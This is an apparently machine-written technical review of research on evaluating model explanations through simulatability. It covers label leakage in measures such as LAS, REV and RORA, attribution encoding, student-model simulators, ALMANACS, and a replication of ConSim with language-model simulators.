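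REV works only if the vacuous rationale leaves some doubt about the answer. If the first language model can predict the answer from it with near certainty, a good explanation can add almost nothing. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports this weakness on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Human explanations scored −0.038 on REV, while a bare statement of the answer scored 0.147.

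### RORA and the leaky words

Jiang and colleagues try to make the evaluation ignore the words that leak. Their method, RORA, has three steps:

1. **Find the leaky words.** A very small model learns to predict the answer from explanations alone, and Integrated Gradients measures which words it relies on. A model this small is unlikely to follow an argument, so those words are probably shortcuts.
2. **Rewrite them.** A language model fills in the marked words again for each possible answer. An explanation that ended "The answer is True" now also exists in a version that ends "The answer is False", while the rest stays mostly the same.
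3. **Train an evaluator on all versions.** The correct answer stays the same across versions, so the rewritten words are no longer a reliable guide to it. A penalty pushes the evaluator towards features that work equally well in every version.

The score is the log probability of the answer given the question and explanation, minus its log probability given the question alone. Explanations often give away the answer in the same sentence as a reason, so deleting the leaky words, though easier, could also remove the reason.

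To test RORA, Jiang and colleagues used explanations whose quality they knew in advance. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human-written explanation was that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people, and that people can ride horses. They also tested the same explanation with "The answer is True" added, a vacuous rationale, and the bare answer. A good measure should give the human-written explanation a similar score with or without the added answer, and give the vacuous rationale and the bare answer much lower scores.

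| Measure on StrategyQA | Human explanation | Human explanation plus answer | Vacuous rationale | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA, T5-Base evaluator | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA, DeBERTa evaluator | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| RORA without the leakage steps | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

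Only the full versions of RORA show the right pattern. The version without the leakage steps scored the bare answer more than five times as high as the human explanation, so those steps make the difference. But with the T5 evaluator, the bare answer still got about a third of the human explanation's score. LAS also scored the bare answer higher than the human explanation (0.506 against 0.365) on ECQA, where it was defined for all four kinds of explanation.

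Jiang and colleagues also scored explanations that four language models wrote for StrategyQA. The RORA scores were 0.283 for GPT-4, 0.253 for GPT-3.5, 0.100 for Llama2-7B and 0.061 for Flan-T5 Large, which matches human raters' order. A simple accuracy gain with no correction for leakage produced the same order, so the ranking is weak evidence for RORA. Its correlation with ratings of individual explanations, 0.36 compared with 0.05 for REV, is better evidence, though still modest.

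RORA has settings for how many words to rewrite and how strongly to enforce the penalty. The results held over a wide range of settings, but a penalty that was too strong made the evaluator ignore nearly everything, and all scores fell towards zero. RORA measures only whether an explanation is informative, not whether it is true.

The StrategyQA test has a more basic limit for research on predicting models. The four language models explained correct answers they had been given, so a high score means that an explanation supports the correct answer, not that it helps anyone predict a model.

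### Leaks in long reasoning

LAS, REV and RORA date from 2020 to 2024, and their evaluators were small models trained mainly on short explanations. Current models often write long chains of thought that state the answer partway through. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how much the opening part of one model's reasoning helps another model, then recalculates the score without the cases where that part already contained the answer. It finds these cases using text patterns for mathematics problems, which match phrases such as "So, the answer should be 104", and using a language model for multiple-choice questions.

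On the MATH and LSAT question sets, the correction moved nearly every model by at most two places in the ranking. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, six of the twelve models moved by three places or more. Leakage can therefore still change which model appears to reason most clearly. This method discards leaking cases, whereas RORA tries to repair them. Discarding them is simpler, but the cases that remain may be the harder ones, where a model takes longer to reach an answer. Poché and colleagues recommend the less demanding check of testing whether an explanation that only names the class beats the real ones.

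### Heatmaps that favour one answer

An attribution can leak the output even though it consists only of parts of the input. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all explain a particular class. An experimenter chooses the class, and the method then scores each feature by how much it supports that class. If the display shows only the highest scores, it leaves out the evidence against the class.

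Their example is a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". Suppose the full note implies a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. An explanation for "will return" might highlight "chest pain" and leave out "denies", and the highlighted words alone could suggest a chance of 80%.

What leaks depends on how the experimenter chooses the class:

- **The true class.** The choice brings in outside information, so the highlighted features can predict the truth better than the complete input does. Jethani and colleagues prove that this is possible.
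- **The model's predicted class.** The prediction comes from the input, so the highlights can't beat the complete input at predicting the truth on average. But they can make the predicted class look more likely than it is.

In simulation tests, an explanation can leak the predicted class. For example, a classifier might narrowly label the review "funny, but far too long" as positive. A heatmap for "positive" would highlight "funny", and one for "negative" would highlight "far too long". A participant who sees "funny" highlighted can guess the output without learning how the classifier weighs humour against length. The meta-predictor experiments avoided this problem by hiding the heatmaps during the test.

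Jethani and colleagues compared ten attribution methods on heart recordings, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge notes. When the methods used the true class, a second model often predicted that class better from the top-ranked features than from all the features. Error in the second model could explain part of this, since it may handle small sets of features better. But methods that don't favour a class showed a much smaller effect, so leakage of the true class was probably the main cause.

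One of those methods, SHAP-KL, credits a feature for keeping the probability of every class close to its value with the complete input, so it should highlight "denies" as well as "chest pain". The advantage of such methods was less clear when the other methods explained the predicted class, as they usually do in practice. Methods like SHAP-KL then scored best on the retina photographs, practically tied for best on the heart recordings, and scored slightly below LIME on the notes. The study involved no human participants, so it doesn't show how often people are misled.

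The choice of which features to highlight can itself be a code. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, imagine a method that highlights a patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it is not. Neither fact bears on pneumonia, yet anyone who knows the code can read off the diagnosis. They call an explanation "encoding" if knowing which features it selected helps predict the label even after one knows the values of those features. In symbols, for a selection *v* with values *a*:

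P(label given that the features in *v* equal *a*, and that the method selected *v*) ≠ P(label given that the features in *v* equal *a*)

An explanation can give the answer away without any intention to deceive. In earlier work that Puli and colleagues cite, some methods learned to explain handwritten digits by selecting a single black background pixel, whose position revealed the digit with over 90% accuracy. Puli and colleagues prove that two common tests of attributions can give such encoding explanations a perfect score. Their own test, STRIPE-X, in theory ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one, and they used it to find encoding in language models' explanations of film reviews. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports deliberate encoding in film reviews, where ten highlighted words were enough to convey the prediction undetected by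 a check meant to catch encoding.

### When naming the answer is part of explaining

Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in an explanation. A doctor who already knows that a model has diagnosed pneumonia wants the reasons, and an explanation that avoided the word "pneumonia" would be harder to read and no more informative. Leakage is a fault in the test because the explanation gets credit for information that the doctor already has.

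Some kinds of explanation are even required to reveal the output. When a model has to pick out the words that justify its answer, researchers often require those words to be enough to produce the answer on their own. LAS would classify every explanation that meets this requirement as leaking. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that the requirement makes sense when the answer is stated in a text, but not when an explanation supplies background knowledge, because that kind of explanation is meant to be read with the question. On a version of CoS-E with five options, adding the question to the human explanation raised accuracy at finding the correct answer from 68.63% to 80.84%.

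Favouring one class can also be useful. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing. A chemist who wants to design such molecules needs to know which parts favour that outcome. The chemist asks the same question about every molecule, so the choice of class reveals nothing about any particular one.

If an explanation names the answer to a question, predicting that answer is not a useful test of the rest of the explanation, so the simulator needs a different question. Sia and colleagues build one from the explanation and give it to the task model. Suppose a model decides that a picture supports the sentence "The dog is barking at the girl" and explains that the dog is an animal. They replace "dog" with "animal" and check whether the model also accepts the new sentence. No simulator reads the explanation, so the answer can't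 leak to one.

This tests whether the model behaves consistently with its explanation, not whether a person could predict the model. It also requires explanations with a simple logical form. Mechanical substitution turns the sentence "the boy is outside" and the explanation that a tire swing is usually installed outside into "the boy is a tire swing". Sia and colleagues therefore used a language model to write the new sentences, but Jiang and colleagues doubt that the approach can handle the more complicated explanations that most tasks need.

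## Student models trained with explanations and tested without them

Colin and colleagues prevented leakage by hiding the heatmaps during the test, and the same design works when the learner is a model. Three projects from 2020 to 2023 used models instead of human participants, and two of them hid the explanations of the test items.

### Two students and a teacher

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) compares the simulator to a graduate school applicant who studies past applications and the committee's decisions on them. If the committee had also explained those decisions, she should be better at predicting its future ones, and the improvement measures the value of the explanations.

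The experiments use a "teacher" (the task model) and a "student" (another model that acts as the simulator). Two copies of the student learn to imitate the teacher from the same examples, but only one copy also gets an explanation with each example. Both copies are then tested on new inputs without explanations.

- A(S, T) = share of test inputs on which student S gives the same output as teacher T
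- benefit = A(S trained with explanations, T) − A(S trained without explanations, T)

The benefit is the simulatability gain, with a trained model as the simulator. An explanation that listed all the teacher's weights would score perfectly but be useless to people. To prevent this, Pruthi and colleagues allow only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words. They also use students whose architecture differs from the teacher's, so copying the weights wouldn't work.

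Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways to train a student model on highlighted words. Attention regularisation, which applies to networks that give each word an attention weight, penalises the student when its weights differ from the highlighting. In multitask learning, the student learns to predict which words are highlighted as well as the teacher's answer.

### Which highlighted words taught the most

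The main teacher was a version of BERT that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.5% accuracy. Seven attribution methods each highlighted 10% of the words in every training review. The methods mostly picked different words. Layer conductance and Integrated Gradients, which are closely related, agreed on 49% of the words they highlighted, but no other pair agreed on more than 30%.

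The three comparison conditions were no highlighting, random highlighting, and a code that marked the first 10% of the words in a positive review and the next 10% in a negative one. The code revealed the answer but not how the teacher reached it.

The table shows simulation accuracy for two of the four students. BERT-base was trained with attention regularisation. The BiLSTM, an older kind of text network without attention weights, was trained with multitask learning.

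| Highlighting | BERT-base, 1,000 reviews | BERT-base, 2,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 4,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | 71.1% | 85.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 92.4% | 75.8% | 86.4% |
| Code for the answer | 82.8% | 88.3% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% | 77.1% | 87.1% |
| Gradient norm | 91.6% | 92.4% | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| Gradient × Input | 91.7% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 85.8% |
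| DeepLIFT | 92.0% | 93.4% | 74.8% | 86.1% |
| Layer conductance | 92.3% | 93.5% | 79.5% | 87.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% | 78.8% | 87.3% |
| Teacher's attention | 93.9% | 95.2% | 78.1% | 88.3% |

Highlighting the words with the highest attention weights in the teacher worked best overall, followed by Integrated Gradients and layer conductance. LIME and the simple gradient methods did little for the BERT students. Attention also did well with the BiLSTM, which can't use attention regularisation, and this suggests that attention regularisation alone doesn't explain its high ranking. Across all combinations of student and learning method, the rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.52, so on average two combinations ranked about three quarters of the pairs of explanations in the same order.

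With 4,000 reviews, the teacher's attention raised the BiLSTM student's accuracy by 7.0 points, random highlighting raised it by 4.7, and the code raised it by 6.3. Pruthi and colleagues do not mark the last two increases as significant, and they conclude that the code does not beat the control. Still, a second task of any kind may have helped this student train, so the comparison with random highlighting matters. Attention's gain over random highlighting is only 2.3 points.

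The students may also have learned more about film reviews than about the teacher. The teacher classified about 93.5% of the test reviews correctly, so a student that always gave the true label would have scored about 93.5%. Trained on 1,000 reviews, BERT-base scored below that without explanations and barely above it with attention highlighting, so better classification of reviews could account for nearly all of its gain. In the multitask version with 8,000 reviews, it scored 94.9% without explanations and 96.6% with attention, which required matching at least 48% of the teacher's errors. Separate scores for the reviews the teacher got wrong would show how much of the gain was specific to the teacher.

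LIME scored highest on two standard measures of faithfulness, which test whether the highlighted words alone reproduce the teacher's output and whether removing them changes it. These measures suit LIME because it calculates its scores by deleting words. As with the heatmaps of huskies and leaves, a high faithfulness score didn't mean that the explanation helped a learner much.

### Explanations in place of examples

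The gain from explanations usually shrank as the students saw more examples. Pruthi and colleagues first tested the design with human teachers, who had labelled film reviews and highlighted the passages that supported their labels. With attention regularisation, the highlights raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% when it trained on 600 reviews, and from 81.1% to 84.0% when it trained on 1,200. A student trained on 600 reviews with highlights was therefore about as accurate as one trained on 1,200 without them. Accuracy fell as the researchers randomly removed more of the highlights (a correlation of −0.72).

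The pattern was clearer in question answering, where a model called SpanBERT answered questions about a passage and marked which phrases in the question and the passage referred to the same thing. The best way of using these markings as explanations added 7.9 points to the student's score with 250 training examples, 2.9 points with 4,000, and none with 16,000. A gain from this design is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of training examples.

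### Thirty human students

Pruthi and colleagues also gave the film-review task to 30 online workers. Each worker studied 40 reviews that came with the teacher's answers and highlights, then predicted the teacher's answers to 20 new reviews without highlights. The researchers used error balancing here. Average accuracy was 69.0% with attention highlights, 68.0% with LIME highlights and 75.0% with random highlights.

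People scored 6 points lower with attention highlights, which had taught the student models best, than with random ones, but none of the differences was significant. The p-value of .14 implies a 95% interval of roughly −14 to +2 points for attention's lead over random highlighting. That lead was between 1 and 3 points for the BERT students, so people might have benefited almost as much as the models did. The study also had no group without highlights, so it can't show whether any of the three kinds helped.

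### Agents that see what a participant sees

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* responds to the mismatch by copying the human study more closely. Its method, SimEvals, trains an algorithm (the "agent") on exactly the information a participant would see on each question, and the right answer. Researchers train a separate agent for each kind of explanation, plus a baseline agent that gets the same information without an explanation. They can then drop explanation methods that don't help an agent before paying for a study with people.

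The agents, unlike Pruthi's students, also see explanations of the test items, so leakage from those explanations can raise their scores, as with LIME on Hase and Bansal's income data.

The researchers ran two new human studies, each with 80 online workers in four equal groups, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and 15 test questions without it:

- **Changing a feature:** A model predicted the price of furniture from its height and length. People judged whether a greater length would raise the predicted price. Each item came from a different model, so nobody could memorise the answers.
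- **Finding a data error:** People looked at plots of a model's behaviour and judged whether someone had filled in missing ages with the average age in its training data.

The second task is about the training data, so it isn't a simulation test. Besides LIME and SHAP, the researchers tested a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each feature and so provides its own explanation.

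| Task | Information | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a feature | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Finding a data error | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | GAM | 100.0% | 64.4% |
| | SHAP | 100.0% | 67.4% |

The agents picked the methods that worked best for people. In the first task, people did significantly better with LIME than with anything else, and in the second, people did significantly better with SHAP and GAM than in the other two conditions. LIME suits the first task because it fits a straight line near the item, and the slope indicates whether the price would rise. A SHAP score instead indicates how much the current length contributes to the price. With only three methods per task, though, the agents had about a one-in-nine chance of picking the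 best methods in both tasks by luck.

The agents' results did not predict people's results well. LIME made the first task almost trivial for the agent, but people averaged 69%, with a wide spread because some never worked out how to use the scores. In pilot studies, people struggled when the furniture had three or more features, and some mistook a definition of the scores in the instructions for a strategy for answering. An agent has neither problem, so a high agent score shows only that the explanations contain the information needed for the task.

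Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, compared agents with professional fraud analysts, who decided whether online purchases were fraudulent. Neither the agents nor the analysts did significantly better with any of three explanation methods than with the fraud model's score alone. The intervals were wide, so this agreement is weak evidence for using agents in place of analysts. The agents predicted the analysts' decisions on individual purchases no better than the fraud model's score did.

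### Questions without a right answer

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) went back to hiding the explanations of test items in *ALMANACS*, a benchmark for explanations of language models. To address the prior-knowledge confound, they also used questions with no objectively right answer. They point out that if a model answers calculus questions well, a calculus lesson would help someone predict its answers without explaining anything about the model.

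The benchmark has yes-or-no questions on 12 topics related to AI safety, including moral dilemmas, hiring and flattery of users. Each topic has 15 templates, and each template has five gaps, each with 15 possible phrases. In one template, a doctor can save either a group of patients or one person, and the phrases determine who they are and what might follow. The training questions use only some of the phrases. Test questions combine those phrases in new ways and add unseen ones, so a predictor can't rely only on similarity to earlier questions. Logistic regression, a simple statistical predictor, did markedly worse on the test questions than on held-out questions that resembled the training set.

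An explainer attaches an explanation to each training question and the task model's answer. A predictor, GPT-4, then gets a test question and the ten most similar training questions, with their answers and explanations. It estimates the probability that the task model will answer yes to the test question. GPT-4 isn't trained for this task and learns about the task model only from the ten examples in its prompt. In the baseline, it gets the same ten examples without explanations.

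Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation:

- **Counterfactuals** gave the most similar training question to which the task model's probability of "yes" differed by more than 0.2.
- **Rationalisations** were the task model's own step-by-step accounts of its answers.
- **Attention** listed the 25 words or word fragments with the highest attention weights.
- **Integrated Gradients** gave a list of the same kind, using that method's scores.

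The main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the task model's probability of "yes", *y*, and the prediction, *p*:

divergence = *y* log(*y*/*p*) + (1 − *y*) log((1 − *y*)/(1 − *p*))

The divergence is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows quickly when a confident prediction is wrong. If the true probability is 0.8, a prediction of 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.09 with natural logarithms, and a prediction of 0.2 gives 0.83. The table shows averages over the 12 topics for two task models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

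| Predictor | Flan-Alpaca (3B) | Vicuna (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the training answers | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, no explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, rationalisations | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method consistently beat the baseline. Counterfactuals had a slight lead on one model, but this may be due to extra examples rather than explanation, because each counterfactual gave GPT-4 another question with its answer. Rationalisations did poorly on Vicuna almost entirely because of one topic, where the divergence rose from 0.12 to 0.27. The average gap between predicted and true probabilities on that topic stayed at 0.12, which suggests that a few confident mistakes caused the increase.

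GPT-4 can use a good explanation. Mills and colleagues replaced the task model with a simple formula and described the formula to GPT-4. A rough description in words reduced the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. But these descriptions covered the whole model, while the four methods explained one answer at a time. Each rationalisation was about the details of a single scenario, and the highlighted words were often uninformative, such as "would" and "choose".

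### Ten people, forty hours each

A later version of *ALMANACS* added human predictors. Ten people worked 40 hours each on 375 questions from five topics, with the same ten examples that GPT-4 saw. Over all five topics, the confidence interval for every kind of explanation overlapped with the interval for no explanation, as it did for GPT-4. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a useful effect, so both results are inconclusive.

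On hiring decisions, rationalisations and highlighted words helped people but not GPT-4. Without them, GPT-4's divergence was already 0.02, which left almost no room for improvement. GPT-4 was also more accurate than people on nearly every topic. Mills and colleagues therefore warn that the benchmark is more likely to miss a real benefit for people than to show a false one.

Results were similar for weaker language models. On three topics, GPT-3.5 predicted Vicuna with a divergence of 0.15 without explanations and 0.12 with rationalisations. GPT-4 reached 0.09 without explanations.

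### What a student can stand in for

Using a trained student avoids practice effects and lets the experimenter control how many examples the student sees and measure its performance before adding explanations. After training on 4,000 reviews without explanations, Pruthi's BERT-base student matched the teacher 93.6% of the time and the BiLSTM 71.1%. The most useful highlighting added 2.4 points for BERT-base and 8.4 for the BiLSTM. The value of an explanation clearly depends on the student, though prior knowledge may not account for the whole difference because the architectures also differ.

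For the same reason, a student model's gain can't be used to predict how much explanations would help people. People don't study 8,000 reviews, and they don't learn through a penalty that adjusts their attention word by word. The ranking of methods may also reflect what suits a network. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, fed attribution scores into the attention of student translation models, and attention was again among the best attribution methods. They also found that the scores helped most when another network could easily learn to reproduce them, which may be unrelated to whether people find a heatmap useful.

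### Newer predictors

In these earlier studies, the simulator was a small trained network or GPT-4. Some researchers still train simulators, but they no longer always withhold explanations during testing. Nourbakhsh and colleagues provide attribution scores during both training and testing, and calculate them from the translation the student has to produce. They call this an "oracle" setting and use the scores only to compare methods. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes a baseline agent trained without explanations, but the other agents receive explanations as part of their input.

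Many newer studies prompt a large language model instead, as *ConSim* does. This is quicker, but researchers can't control the model's prior knowledge, since nobody knows exactly what it has learned. Poché and colleagues found that the language model may not need the explanation at all.

The explanations have changed too. The null result for highlighted words in *ALMANACS* may be partly due to their format. When Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini the single most influential word from a passage, its predictions hardly changed, but giving it the most influential sentence raised exact matches by 10 to 17 points. Mayne and colleagues found that a language model's own explanations can also help, even for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than either task model in *ALMANACS*. Their simulator predicted answers about closely related cases, which may be easier than generalising from ten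 examples.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026), however, tested five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and found no benefit from two models' ordinary explanations. After the researchers trained those two models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weaker simulators but misled the stronger ones.

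## Language models that predict without using the explanation

A language model can sort film reviews, biographies and news stories without an explanation of how a particular classifier does so. It is a cheap simulator, but it has a lot of prior knowledge. *ConSim* tried to remove that advantage by hiding the class names. In a replication from September 2026, Poché and colleagues found that simulators seemed to do the task themselves when the names were visible, and that explanations scored better for revealing the names when they were hidden.

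### A seven-dollar ranking

*ConSim* ranks methods that explain a text classifier through concepts. As in CRAFT, a concept is a pattern in the classifier's internal activations. For each concept, the simulator usually receives the five words that activate it most strongly. The methods find concepts in different ways. For example, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that describes each text with only a few active concepts, while singular value decomposition (SVD) captures as much information as possible with few concepts in total.

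The test resembles the meta-predictor experiments, with GPT-4o-mini in place of people. GPT-4o-mini gets a description of the task and, in some conditions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class. In most conditions it then sees 20 texts with the classifier's outputs. Finally, it predicts the outputs for 20 new texts, shown without explanations. The classifier is right on half of the 40 texts, but they are split at random, so it is right on half of the test texts only on average. If GPT-4o-mini always gave the true label, it could easily score 40% or 60% in a single run. Repeating the test evens this out and costs little. Running more than 23,000 prompts through GPT-4o-mini cost about $7, whereas Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task with people at about $50.

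With the real class names, explanations made no clear difference to the scores, and *ConSim* suggests that GPT-4o-mini took a shortcut and ignored the concepts. The experiment therefore included versions with neutral labels, in which "surgeon" became "Class_0". Explanations clearly helped in those versions. Across all conditions, non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first, SAEs also beat the no-explanation baseline, and SVD fell below it. Two Gemini models produced nearly the same order. The versions with neutral labels probably account for most of this ranking, since explanations made so little difference in the others.

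Agreement among language models doesn't show that people would rank the methods the same way, and *ConSim* states that there is no proof they would. It relies partly on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, in which Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) replaced the participants in an earlier study of explanations with seven language models. The two best models reproduced six of the earlier study's nine statistical outcomes. They did best on predicting the AI system's output and worst on rating their own confidence. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one earlier study, and that study's results may have been in the models' training data.

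### Four simulators and 50 draws

Poché and colleagues kept the design but used one ready-made classifier for each of six datasets. The datasets covered film reviews, news, emotions and biographies sorted by occupation. Two of them have 28 classes, so the researchers used groups of three classes that the classifier often confused. They drew the texts 50 times, which gave 1,000 test predictions for each condition and group of classes.

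They also added two other kinds of explanation, LIME's word scores and written rationales. The simulators were four language models with at most 15 billion parameters. There were two baselines:

- **Names only:** the task description and the class names.
- **Examples:** the same, plus 20 texts with the classifier's outputs.

The table shows how each explanation changed the score with real class names. "Higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from the matching baseline.

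| Explanation | Baseline | Qwen-3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts for each class | Names only | higher | higher | higher | no clear change |
| Concepts for each class | Examples | higher | no clear change | higher | lower |
| Concepts for each class and example | Examples | higher | higher | higher | lower |
| LIME scores for each example | Examples | higher | no clear change | no clear change | lower |
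| Written rationale for each example | Examples | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change | lower |

For the first three simulators, average scores were between 64% and 68%, and concepts usually added one to three points. The significance tests treat repeated draws from the same datasets as separate observations, so they show that the gains are unlikely to be luck on these datasets but don't show whether they would appear on new ones. LIME's one success may also slightly overstate how much it helps, because Poché and colleagues chose it over nine other attribution methods for scoring best with Qwen, the only simulator it then helped.

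Llama showed the opposite pattern. Poché and colleagues note that it was the least capable of the four simulators and that the results would look more consistent without it. But dropping a simulator after seeing its results would hide the useful finding that the same explanations can help one simulator and mislead another.

### Errors in common

The names-only baseline measures prior knowledge directly, because the simulator has seen none of the classifier's behaviour. Its scores above 0.7 on several datasets mean that the simulator matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if it also matched every correct output (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). If it matched only 90% of the correct outputs, it would need to match at least 50% of the errors.

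Different readers may make the same mistake on some texts. A surgeon is also a physician, so a biography may fit either label, and any reader might choose the one marked wrong in the dataset. Errors in the dataset's labels could have the same effect. As an invented example, suppose a classifier disagrees with the dataset's label on 10% of texts, and on 4% of all texts the label is wrong and the classifier is right. Those texts make up 40% of the classifier's supposed errors. Balancing raises their share of the test from 4% to 20%, and a simulator that always gave the sensible answer would score 0.7. Poché and colleagues don't report how many labels are wrong, so it's unclear how much of the result label errors explain.

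Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. These figures may not apply directly to the classifiers in the replication, which were mostly small specialised networks, but they suggest that shared errors could be a bigger problem when one large language model predicts another.

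The film reviews from IMDB were an exception. The simulators mostly gave each review's true sentiment, and they matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time. Balancing worked as intended, since knowing the task alone gave about 50% accuracy. Explanations could have raised accuracy well above that, but they didn't help.

### Dentists, physicians and surgeons

One group of classes in the biography dataset was dentist, physician and surgeon. SAE and SVD described the classifier in very different terms. These are the most prominent words for each class, slightly shortened:

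| Class | SAE | SVD |
|---|---|---|
| Dentist | "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" (in favour) | "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" (against) |
| Physician | "Hematology/Oncology, hospital/clinic" (in favour) | "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" (in favour) |
| Surgeon | "hospital/clinic, medical-surgical" (in favour) | none shown |

With the real class names, the two methods had the same average score, 0.712. Poché and colleagues take this as a sign that the content of the explanations hardly mattered, because SAE's words look much more sensible than SVD's. But a language model already knows that dentists treat teeth, so it learns very little about this classifier from SAE's words. SVD's words are stranger but, if accurate, more specific. They imply that academic vocabulary pushes the classifier away from "dentist" and towards "physician", which would be hard to guess from the occupations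 alone. The equal scores could mean that the simulator ignored both explanations, or that it read both and found little it could use.

Once the classes are renamed, the simulator has to choose between Class_6, Class_19 and Class_25, and the words in an explanation can help identify them. If "teeth" counts in favour of Class_6, the simulator can infer that Class_6 means dentist and then sort the biographies as before. SVD's words don't reveal which class is which. The 20 examples help somewhat, but the classifier got about half of them wrong, which makes them confusing.

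Poché and colleagues tested this with a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is just the name of a class. The explanation for Class_6 is, in effect, "dentist", which gives no information about how the classifier decides. When the real class names were visible, the baseline's score differed by 0.2 points from the score with no explanation. When neutral labels replaced the names, it beat every other method, with an average lead of 13.8 points over no explanation and 2.2 points over SAE, the closest competitor.

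An explanation can therefore do well in the renamed test by revealing what the labels mean. This is a form of label leakage, although the simulator never sees an explanation of a test item. Hiding class names inside the explanations wouldn't prevent it, because "teeth" identifies a dentist almost as well as "dentist" does. The original ranking may partly reflect how clearly each method's words identify the classes. Like the vacuous rationale in REV, classes-as-concepts is a baseline that a method has to beat to show that it conveys anything more.

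### Empty explanations or a simulator that ignores them

Poché and colleagues leave open two interpretations of the small gains. The explanations may add little to the information the simulator already has, or the simulator may not use them because labelling a text directly is easier than working out how the classifier would label it. They call the second the shortcut hypothesis and find it more plausible than three kinds of explanation all failing separately.

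Their other evidence fits both readings. Any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction for 77% to 90% of texts, even when one version contained only the class names. A simulator that ignored the explanations would produce this pattern, but so would one that took them into account, if they contained nothing new. On IMDB, the simulators kept giving the true sentiment even though the examples showed that the classifier was wrong about half the time. This is also weaker evidence than it looks, because no other strategy would have scored better unless the simulators could tell which reviews the classifier would get wrong.

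The results with renamed classes rule out the simplest version of the shortcut hypothesis. The simulators used the explanations when they needed to know what a label meant. If they ignored explanations at other times, it was probably because they could predict the model without them.

The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to be the cause. The standard prompt asked the simulator to classify each text without mentioning that another model had produced the labels, so the simulator could reasonably have classified the texts itself. Poché and colleagues tried a version that told Qwen to reproduce another classifier's output even when Qwen disagreed, but scores generally went down.

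*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) provides better evidence that small models keep relying on prior knowledge, because its prompts held all the necessary information. Language models were given examples with systematically reversed labels, so that every favourable film review was labelled negative. After eight such examples, a version of Llama-3.1-8B followed the reversed rule on only about 53% of sentences from film reviews. The rule was simple and had no exceptions, so uninformative examples can't explain the failure. Correctly labelled examples helped the same model much more on a task it was bad at, raising its accuracy at spotting duplicate questions from 41% to 78%.

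Explanations in the replication also helped most on a hard task, with the clearest gains in telling apart similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the baselines were lower. When a simulator's answer is uncertain, it may rely more on the explanation, as the shortcut hypothesis predicts. But a lower baseline also leaves more room for improvement.

The first reading is probably right about the written rationales. Most of the classifiers can't generate text, so a separate language model with 2 billion parameters wrote the rationales without access to the classifiers' reasoning. These rationales could easily give sensible reasons for a label without containing any information about how the classifier behaves.

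An experiment could separate the two readings by training a classifier to have a known quirk, such as labeling every review that mentions a sequel as negative. One of two groups of prompts would state the rule. If the simulator ignored the stated rule, it would be taking a shortcut. If it followed the rule, the explanations in the replication were more likely the problem. The closest existing result is in *ALMANACS*, where GPT-4 predicted the outputs of a simple formula much better after reading a description of it.

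### Changing the test

Poché and colleagues recommend including a baseline like classes-as-concepts and using several simulators. They suggest reporting each simulator's results separately and giving more weight to the capable ones. They also recommend running enough repetitions to measure small effects, and reporting effect sizes as well as statistical significance.

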